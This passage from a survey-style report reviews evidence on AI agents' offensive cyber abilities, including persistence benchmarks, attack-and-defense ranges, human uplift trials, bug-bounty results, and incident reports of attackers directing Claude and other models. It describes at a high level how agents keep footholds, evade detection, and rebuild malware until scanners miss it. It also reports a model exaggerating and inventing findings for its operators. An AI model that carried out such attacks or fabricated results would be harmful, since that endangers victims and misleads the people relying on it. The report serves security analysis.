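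Liu and colleagues found similarly uneven performance on AgentCyberRange in June 2026. Leading systems could exploit real web vulnerabilities and make progress through company-like networks, but their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with the long series of steps after a break-in.

### Keeping a foothold

An agent can usually complete a range without keeping access for long, because the attack ends when it reaches its goal and nobody restarts the machines or changes the passwords in the meantime. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested foothold maintenance separately. In each of 203 tasks, the agent starts with limited access to a compromised computer and tries to make that access last. The testers then withdraw the agent's original login, restart services or reboot the machine, and check whether the agent can still get back in.

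A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. By that generous standard, success rates ranged from 27.6% for Kimi K2.6 to 44.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44.8% excludes 22 tasks that the safety policy of OpenAI's coding tool blocked in all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.4% of all 203 tasks when run with a standard harness.

The benchmark also records how far each attempt got. The table follows GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness.

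| Stage reached | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Prepared a valid mechanism for returning | 74.9% |
| Got the computer to accept it | 56.2% |
| Showed that it worked under normal conditions | 48.3% |
| Kept access after losing the original login | 46.3% |
| Kept access after services or processes restarted | 45.8% |
| Kept access after a reboot or similar reset | 44.8% |
| Did all of this without damaging the computer's normal functions | 42.4% |

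The overall score of 42.4% does not show when the agents failed. Most failures happened before the testers disrupted anything. Once a mechanism worked under normal conditions, it survived every later stage about 93% of the time. So setting up a foothold on an unfamiliar system was harder for these agents than keeping it.

Success fell sharply, to between 5.5% and 13.3%, on 128 tasks with native defenses, such as requiring approved digital signatures before a program can run. The comparison with the full set is not exact, because Chen and colleagues left out tasks for which such defenses would be unusual. None of the defenses involved a person or an AI system looking for the intruder. The study did not test the Astra models.

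How much these scores matter depends on what the attacker wants. The dental gang could copy the patient records and lock the booking system in one night, so it might not care whether its access survived a reboot, but a spy who wants to read a company's email for a year would care a great deal. Chen and colleagues' rule against damaging the computer also fits the spy better than the gang, although the gang too has a reason to avoid damage that can alert its victims before it has finished.

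### Contests in which the other side responds

In an attack-and-defense contest, two teams each get a copy of the same vulnerable machine and try to break into the other's copy while protecting their own. In *Cybersecurity AI: Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 of these contests, each 15 minutes long, on the training platform Hack The Box. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, attacked and defended for both teams.

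| Outcome | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 (28%) |
| Attacker gained full control | 1 (2%) |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 (24%) |
| Defender did both and kept the opponent out | 7 (15%) |

Both sides' success rates fell at every stage. Only three matches ended in a win for a team that had captured flags, and the most common result was a draw in which neither team captured any. The short time limit makes these figures poor evidence about persistence, because they don't distinguish an agent that would have succeeded in an hour from one that would never have succeeded.

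The study presents its results as a challenge to the idea that AI favors attackers. Defenders did better than attackers when fixing one flaw counted as success, but there was no statistically significant difference when they also had to keep services running or keep the opponent out. With so few matches, this does not show that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest standard, the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for defenders to attackers succeeding 30 percentage points more often.

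In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a later paper in the same line of work, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into larger networks. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders could change firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, replace passwords and isolate machines. On two networks from a public platform, the attacker had one hour per session to capture as many flags as possible.

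| Defense | Flags captured on the small network (6 available) | Flags captured on the large network (30 available) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| An AI defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
| An AI defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One AI defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker could usually go around it. On the small network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, and the attacker exploited the same flaw on the server next to it. Defending every machine stopped the attacker entirely, and on the large network this cost as little as $1.31 in model usage.

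However, the defenders on the large network stopped the attacker by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable. A dental clinic that did this would protect its records but lose its booking system, which is much of the harm the gang threatened. The score counted only captured flags, so it did not penalize the defenders for the disruption. In the attack-and-defense contests, which rewarded teams for keeping services running, more than half of the defenders who fixed a flaw failed to keep their services fully available.

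Two professional training exercises gave more mixed results. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a simulation of a technology company, a defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines it captured by 45%. These defenders had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network and administrator passwords. Real defenders also know their networks better than intruders do, but few have half an hour's warning.

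The company scenario also shows why fast detection isn't enough. When the researchers used Alias Robotics' smaller model as the defender instead, it detected the attacker ten times faster. But it then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of systems it was meant to protect. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defense. Error recovery mattered at least as much for the defender as for the attacker, though evaluators usually discuss it as a skill of attackers.

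*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* says in summary that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. That range can't include the single-machine defenses, against which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the professional exercises. That company and Alias Robotics both have an interest in showing that their products are useful.

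*BlueSTAR* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a business could tolerate a defense. Its measure of success counted both how far the attacker got and the harm done by the defense itself. It tested an AI defender on live networks that combined office and industrial systems. Fixed rules handled clear threats quickly, while a language model connected clues from different machines over time. Adding the language model let the system contain attacks that the rules alone could not, without making it worse at containing the others.

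Even a capable AI defender needs permission to act. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggle to keep pace. The defenders that did best in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* controlled every machine and could cut off any of them without approval. A company might reasonably refuse to give an AI agent that much control.

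AI attackers have trouble avoiding detection, and this ability has improved more slowly than their ability to break in. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an NCSC assessment from March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In AgentCyberRange, agents could alter their attacks to get past the defenses on a machine, but they still left warning signs. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at Irregular's evasion tasks, despite large gains elsewhere.

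Zero Energy had endpoint protection but nobody to act on an alert, so the strongest models in these tests did not face the opponents that Claude Opus 4.6 did. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. On such ranges, speed alone could separate models that scored equally well. If defenders found half of all intruders within ten hours, an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would go undiscovered 34% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run was almost three times as long, and an attack of that length would go undiscovered 5% of the time.

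## Trials with people and tests on real systems

Simulated networks leave out the people who use AI to attack and much of the disorder of real systems. Controlled trials include people, comparing those who have AI with those who don't. In live tests, agents work on real systems with the owners' permission.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

Uplift is how much AI improves an attacker's results. AISI commissioned the research organization RAND to measure it in a randomized trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked through challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish. Half the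 participants could use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots.

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

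This is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 40 people, and a difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The true effect could then be anything from nothing to almost 40 points. The harder chains provide even weaker evidence, because a little help won't show up on a challenge that almost everyone fails.

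AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. AI seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to get started, but to have helped less at later steps. An attacker who stalls after the first few steps does little damage.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either, and they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, the real gain in speed was larger.

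The models were fairly good at puzzles. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved about 46% of Cybench tasks in single attempts. On Cybench the model worked as an agent, but in RAND's trial a person had to carry out each step. Even if a chatbot suggested the right command, the participant still had to run it, notice when an error message mattered, describe it accurately and decide whether to carry on. The participant's persistence or ability to recover from errors could easily have been the main limit, whatever the model knew.

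Chatbots in 2025 that scored well on puzzles did not give their users a large, measurable advantage. RAND's trial assigned AI access at random, so it is better evidence about uplift than any comparison of people who chose for themselves whether to use AI. But it can't separate the effect of the model's ability from the effects of the user's patience and the model's safeguards. Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

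### The same challenges with a coding agent

RAND then repeated the challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had failed the harder challenges after up to eight hours. The agent's prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when processes hung.

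The user took the work from each step to the next in the trial, but the agent did this in the retest, so the user's patience and skill hardly mattered. An onboarding advantage is much more valuable if an agent takes over after the first step.

However, Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in the trial, so the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from using a better model and how much from letting it act as an agent. Running GPT-5 as an agent on the same challenges, or giving novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, would help separate the two effects.

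The retest also included no novices. RAND's researchers reasonably infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get similar results, but a real beginner might choose a bad target or give up when a process hangs. At least one model also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money but made the second model look better than it was. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could also build on an earlier break-in if the system's owners had only partly cleaned up after it.

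Human trials are slow, which is a serious drawback when AI capabilities are improving quickly. RAND published the first study in May 2026, about nine months after the models its participants used were at the frontier. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber time horizons would have nearly quadrupled in that period. RAND now recommends tests with active defenders, because its own challenges, like other CTFs, are close to saturation.

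Other evidence about who benefits from AI is less controlled. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin within six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. The case shows that a beginner can now find such a flaw with AI, but not how often beginners succeed, since failed attempts are less likely to be written about.

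*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) suggests the opposite, based on a three-day contest on Hack The Box. Elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. But the 120 AI-assisted teams had chosen to use AI and may have differed from the 958 human-only teams in other ways. RAND's estimates, which favor novices, are too imprecise to contradict these results. We don't yet know whether AI helps beginners or experts more.

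### Agents and professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues compared AI agents with ten security professionals at finding flaws in a large university's live computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines of many kinds. The professionals each received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. The agents included ARTEMIS, a new system in which a supervising model sends out helper agents and a separate component checks their findings. One version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5, and another used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

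| Participant | Flaws reported | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (the Cybench agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

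Lin and colleagues deliberately scored technically complex exploits higher, even though this was a test of breadth and professional testers usually look for easy flaws first. This hardly affected the best agent's rank, which would have been third by number of valid findings and second by their severity.

The three agents that used GPT-5 provide some of the clearest evidence that puzzle scores can fail to measure persistence. On Cybench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks with GPT-5 and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent. It had only two more valid findings, but its findings were more serious and more complex on average. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS took notes, summarized its progress and kept working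 for the full ten hours that counted.

ARTEMIS also missed some flaws that people found. Lin and colleagues picked four of these and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength, with two hours for each attempt. It found all four at least once. With the weakest hints, such as just the machine's name, it usually reported a minor flaw and moved on. This suggests that ARTEMIS had less trouble carrying out an attack than recognizing what was worth attacking, and a CTF reveals much of what is worth attacking.

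ARTEMIS also benefited from moving on quickly. It could investigate up to eight leads at once, while one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The agent was poor at using graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on after modern browsers would not load its web page.

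SC Media reports a clearer failure of error recovery, in which an agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls looking for a way into a system without finding one. A human analyst found an exposed management page with a default password and gained full access in about five minutes. The case comes from the study behind Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, in which all the models solved the same nine of ten narrower challenges. The researchers concluded that agents tended to repeat a method after it had failed, while people were better at changing approach.

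In their summary, Lin and colleagues report that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 per hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 per hour. Over ten hours, the model costs come to about $30 per valid finding for the cheaper version and $66 for the better one. At $60 per hour, the professionals would have averaged about $87 per valid finding. These figures exclude the time of the researcher who watched each agent throughout its run.

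The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. All participants started with a student account and had to avoid disruptive actions. The study is therefore good evidence about breadth, but not about getting past defenders. It reports only one run per agent set-up, so it can't show how reliable any set-up was. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw, so the network was not an especially hard target.

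### XBOW and bug bounties

In a bug-bounty program, a company invites outsiders to report flaws in its systems, usually for money. In 2025 an AI system from the security company XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs many of these programs. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that the system later reached first place worldwide. Real companies judged its reports, and the targets ranged from new technology to 30-year-old systems.

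XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and program owners or XBOW itself had classified 886 of them when the company published *The Road to Top 1*. These figures, which appear in the article, contradict its statement that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or acknowledged | 433 | 49% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 23% |
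| "Informative" (no action needed) | 209 | 24% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |

Duplicates are usually real flaws that someone else reported first, so they are evidence of XBOW's technical ability. The "informative" reports are harder to interpret because many described kinds of flaws that a program had excluded. The share of reports that were wrong or unimportant is therefore between 4% and 28%.

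XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. Software had also checked them, for example by opening a website in a browser to confirm that an attack ran. The table therefore measures the whole process, including these checks, and the model's own error rate could be much higher. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, warning an audience not to trust language models that claim to have found a flaw. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) explains that a strict check reduces false reports but can also reject real flaws.

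People also helped choose XBOW's targets. The company built a scoring system to pick promising ones from hundreds of thousands of possibilities, and its staff did some of the sorting by hand. Its founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* that XBOW is completely autonomous but that someone has to decide where to point it.

XBOW's record is impressive evidence of breadth, but it is nearly useless as a measure of reliability because the company doesn't report how many targets yielded no flaws. A thousand reports would indicate much higher reliability if they came from 2,000 websites than if they came from 200,000. Over one 90-day period, program owners rated 59% of the flaws medium and 6% critical. The record also contains little about lateral movement, maintaining a foothold or avoiding an alert defender, because a bounty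 hunter can stop after proving that a flaw exists.

### AISI's own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's tests of models on a copy of its own research platform, which runs in a commercial cloud. The tests assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data. One model found a way to get the data that required five independent steps. Finding it cost less than £150 in model usage, and the whole two-week exercise cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

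Nobody had designed this weakness as a challenge, and the platform's own engineers had missed it, so the case is good evidence that models can solve difficult problems in real systems. Both an autonomous agent and a researcher working with a model found the underlying misconfiguration, so the discovery probably wasn't a fluke. However, AISI doesn't give a success rate, and a result from one organization's cloud is little evidence of how well models would do on other systems.

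The attack began with legitimate access, so it doesn't show that the agent could have broken in from outside. The copy had exactly the same detection as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of its more aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A cautious security team might have caught the agent before it finished, depending on how soon the alert came and whether anyone acted on it.

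The exercise also shows that a method with a low model bill can still take a lot of human time. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to set up, and it produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many turned out to be harmless, deliberate design choices, or problems that another part of the system already prevented. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took more human time than any other.

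### Zero-days in widely used software

Evidence about the hardest attacks grew rapidly in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. This claim concerns peak difficulty, but Anthropic also published a result closer to a success rate. In repeated attempts to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. As on AISI's ranges, higher peak difficulty came with much greater reliability.

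OpenAI tested a forthcoming model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on Android phones and most cloud servers. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, the run validated 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine, at a cost of $1.2 million. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes the stages:

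1. Agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach.
2. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws in this code within 12 hours.
3. A third group reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines.
4. Exploit-writing agents worked on the most promising ones and produced 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, with a standard system's protections switched on.

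The average cost per flaw was about $1,280. This isn't a reliable estimate of what a criminal would pay for a single exploit, because much of the expense may lie in the early search, but it does show that exploits for widely used software no longer depend on a lucky run. In a sample of 166, OpenAI also found ten techniques that were new to its researchers and to the outside experts they asked.

However, these exploits help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine. People were also already discussing a third of the flaws publicly, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

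The absence of defenders matters much less here than in a network attack, since criminals can also look for exploits on their own machines. The test conditions differ from a criminal's mainly because OpenAI had its own money, a specially built set-up and access to an unreleased model. This kind of test measures the ability to find and exploit new flaws, but leaves out choosing a victim, breaking in from outside and everything that happens after the machine is compromised.

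### Who checks the findings

People check most published results about AI-found flaws, which can hide the model's errors. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and security specialists had examined 1,752 of them. About 91% of those examined were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidates of all severities and had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

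Results look worse when the software's maintainers check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports on 34 findings that Anthropic's new scanning service sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine. One project is a small sample, and some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs. Even so, a model's high accuracy on the flaws it rates most serious doesn't extend to everything it reports.

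False reports waste more of defenders' time than attackers'. A maintainer has to read a report to find out that it is wrong, whereas an attacker can often just run the exploit. In an early version of OpenAI's Linux test, human reviewers found that in 20 of the 200 successes the agents claimed, the agent had gained control through a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI had to count these as errors, though they would have been just as useful to an attacker.

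VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also argues that the danger looks exaggerated. It traced the discovery of 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. But Anthropic reports flaws to the people who can fix them, which a criminal would not do, so the low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence of what attackers could achieve with the same model.

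VulnCheck's argument about repairs is stronger. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November and marked only 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger also seems to undercount, since VulnCheck traced twice as many cataloged flaws to Anthropic as the ledger marks as fixed. Still, thousands of reported flaws may remain unfixed, and another capable model could find them.

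*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Attackers are known to have exploited only about one in 431 of the year's new flaws, according to Google data up to August (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Flaws that AI had probably found were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, though Google thinks this mostly reflects where researchers point their agents. A defensive AI agent found one of these flaws in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

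## Reported attacks that used AI

The best evidence of how attackers choose to use AI comes from reports on real incidents, since authorized tests on real networks can show only what an AI system is able to do. Most of these reports come from companies that sell AI models, cloud services or security products. Each describes one incident in detail without a comparison group, so it can show that something is possible, and sometimes which ability decided the outcome, but not how common such attacks are.

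### The FortiGate campaign

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker gained access to more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These are firewalls that many organizations also use to let staff connect remotely. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign, which Amazon's investigators reconstructed from files the attacker left on a publicly accessible server.

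The attacker was probably one person or a small group looking for money. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in FortiGate software. The devices had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. A gang that worked this way would try common passwords on firewalls everywhere, and might get into a few dental clinics without needing to email a clerk.

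The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts that sorted the stolen settings and mapped victims' networks, and to produce step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The attacker decided what to attack and ran standard hacking tools.

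This incident is the clearest example of why breadth matters. The attack had no hard technical step, so a model's peak score on hacking puzzles would have mattered very little. The attacker needed a large amount of ordinary code and a way to keep track of hundreds of victims. AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

The attacker showed little persistence against any one target. According to the attacker's notes, attacks repeatedly failed because the victim had updated the software, closed the necessary ports or was running a version without the flaw. When a plan failed, the attacker could not debug the exploit or think of another approach, and moved on to easier targets. The campaign lasted more than five weeks, but the attacker mostly repeated one routine.

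Moving on was also sensible. If another weakly protected firewall takes almost no effort to find, spending a day on a well-protected one is a waste of time. This attacker could manage without persistence, but a model that kept trying and repaired failed exploits might have got them into the well-protected networks too.

The damage is unclear. In several organizations the attacker copied the full database of account credentials and targeted the backup servers, which criminals often do before locking a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Amazon does not report that any files were locked, or how many devices the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. Criminals were guessing passwords on exposed devices long before language models existed, so some of these victims would probably have lost control of their firewalls without AI.

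### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

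Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to enter more systems, and the choice of what data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

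These figures measure the amount of labor but not how important it was to the operation. If the person spent the ten minutes rejecting a false lead that would have exposed the whole operation, that work may have mattered more than the model's four hours.

The model often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. How big an obstacle depends on what needs checking. An attacker can test a password in a few seconds, but it takes much longer to find out that a supposedly secret document is worthless.

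The operation showed persistence, though not all of it came from the model. The group had built software around Claude that recorded the state of each attack, so work could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct the earlier progress. The hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed lasting access to other teams for longer-term spying, so keeping that access seems to have mattered.

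Outside researchers soon criticized the evidence. The report names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as network addresses that other defenders could look for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about this omission. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could be getting so much more out of the models than everyone else did.

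The estimate that the model did 80% to 90% of the work is especially hard to check. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the total may leave out work that people did elsewhere, which would make the model's share look too large. Anthropic also benefits if customers think its models are powerful, although it had reason not to want to announce that spies had used one.

Within a year, several other organizations had described attacks in which agents carried out most of the work. Those reports weaken Tentler's doubt and make Anthropic's account more plausible. The complaint about missing evidence still holds, because nobody outside the company has been able to confirm the details.

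### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking operations on its more capable Mythos and Fable models. The table shows five of the groups.

| Group | What AI did | What people did | Result |
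|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Looked for exposed passwords and keys, explored victims' systems, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded money | Many breaches, some of which exposed hundreds or thousands of the victim's customers |
| GTG-20006, Russian spies | Ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Chose targets and refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organizations targeted, and over 300,000 identity records stolen from one of them |
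| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Searched for new software flaws day and night, scanned foreign governments' networks | Built the system and took part in intrusions | About 50 organizations targeted, with access to systems or data at three or more |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | Wrote exploits, explored networks, helped build a search engine for stolen data | Chose political targets and directed the agents | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
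| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Chose the targets and the goal | Stole keys from an AI vendor, but never reached the unreleased model it wanted |

The ShinyHunters affiliates relied on breadth and speed. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a third intrusion, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

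Their results also suggest that broad harm does not always require many break-ins. An affiliate breached one software supplier and obtained data from about 200 of the supplier's customers. A breach of another supplier exposed thousands of customer organizations, more than the FortiGate attacker could have reached through 600 firewalls. A test that counts compromised machines or networks would record each supplier breach as a single success.

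GTG-20006 shows the value of error recovery. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer did, and only then prepared it for use. The group could check each new version before releasing it, so failed attempts did little harm, and even a success rate like GPT-6 Astra's on Irregular's evasion tasks, only about half, could be enough. An agent already inside a victim's network can't test its attempts this way first. Anthropic writes only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory".

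Anthropic makes the two most serious qualifications. It writes that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including which targets to choose and how to make money from the results. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because people directed every step in several of the worst compromises.

### When technical ability decided the outcome

Anthropic says the attacks in its report were familiar and that none depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Attackers got much of their access through stolen passwords, outdated equipment and exposed services. But hard technical work made a difference in some incidents.

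The best example is GTG-50029, an activist who used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented race condition in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid password, and it worked on at least four victims' sites. A few months later, in July 2026, leading agents in hacking competitions still tended to fail puzzles involving race conditions. A person was guiding Claude in the WordPress case, which may be why it succeeded.

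Even in this case, the exploit explains only part of the result. If the four sites belonged to four different targets, the activist got into the other ten or more some other way. At one company that manages political campaigns, the agents collected about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, through a search function the company had left exposed. The activist also planted malicious code in one victim's backups, so that restoring them, even after a competent clean-up, would let the activist back in.

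GTG-10007 had more technical ability but achieved less. Two of its operators were undergraduates. Using automated research, the group found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them on its own copies. In one month, it also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. The group tried to exploit that kind of equipment at several government organizations. Anthropic does not report that any of those attempts succeeded, and does not link any breach to one of the new flaws. The group got at least some of its access through weak or stolen passwords. Its exploits may still do harm later, particularly if the operators sell them or pass them to someone with better targets.

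The third case involves criminals who planned to attack many organizations at once. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes attackers developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular system administration tool. Google inferred that a model had helped from the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and an invented severity score. The flaw was the kind of logic error that Google says language models find more easily than traditional scanners do.

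The exploit has no known victims. Google's report of the flaw to the tool's developer may have stopped the attack in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had also made errors that probably interfered with the exploit's use. The exploit also required a valid username and password. An evaluator would rightly count a working zero-day as a high peak, but an attack using this one still depended on reliable engineering and a supply of stolen passwords.

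In the GTG-50020 case, the attacker failed at its hardest goal, which was to get access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways, and none worked. It had also found one method that worked against an AI vendor and repeated it, with small changes, against about 30 companies. Attacking widely and persistently was evidently not enough against the best-protected target. The claim that nobody reached the model comes from Anthropic, which was defending it.

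Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The model's technical ability may still be important. If every attacker can rent the same skilled model, skill will no longer distinguish them, even if none of them could succeed without it.

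### Ready-made frameworks for attackers

GTG-1002 built its own software for directing agents, but later attackers could download theirs. According to Anthropic, the activist GTG-50029 used publicly available frameworks like PentAGI in the spring of 2026. ARTEX, an open-source framework that appeared in July, turns a goal written in plain language into tasks for a team of agents. Its developer released it for authorized security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies were already circulating widely by then.

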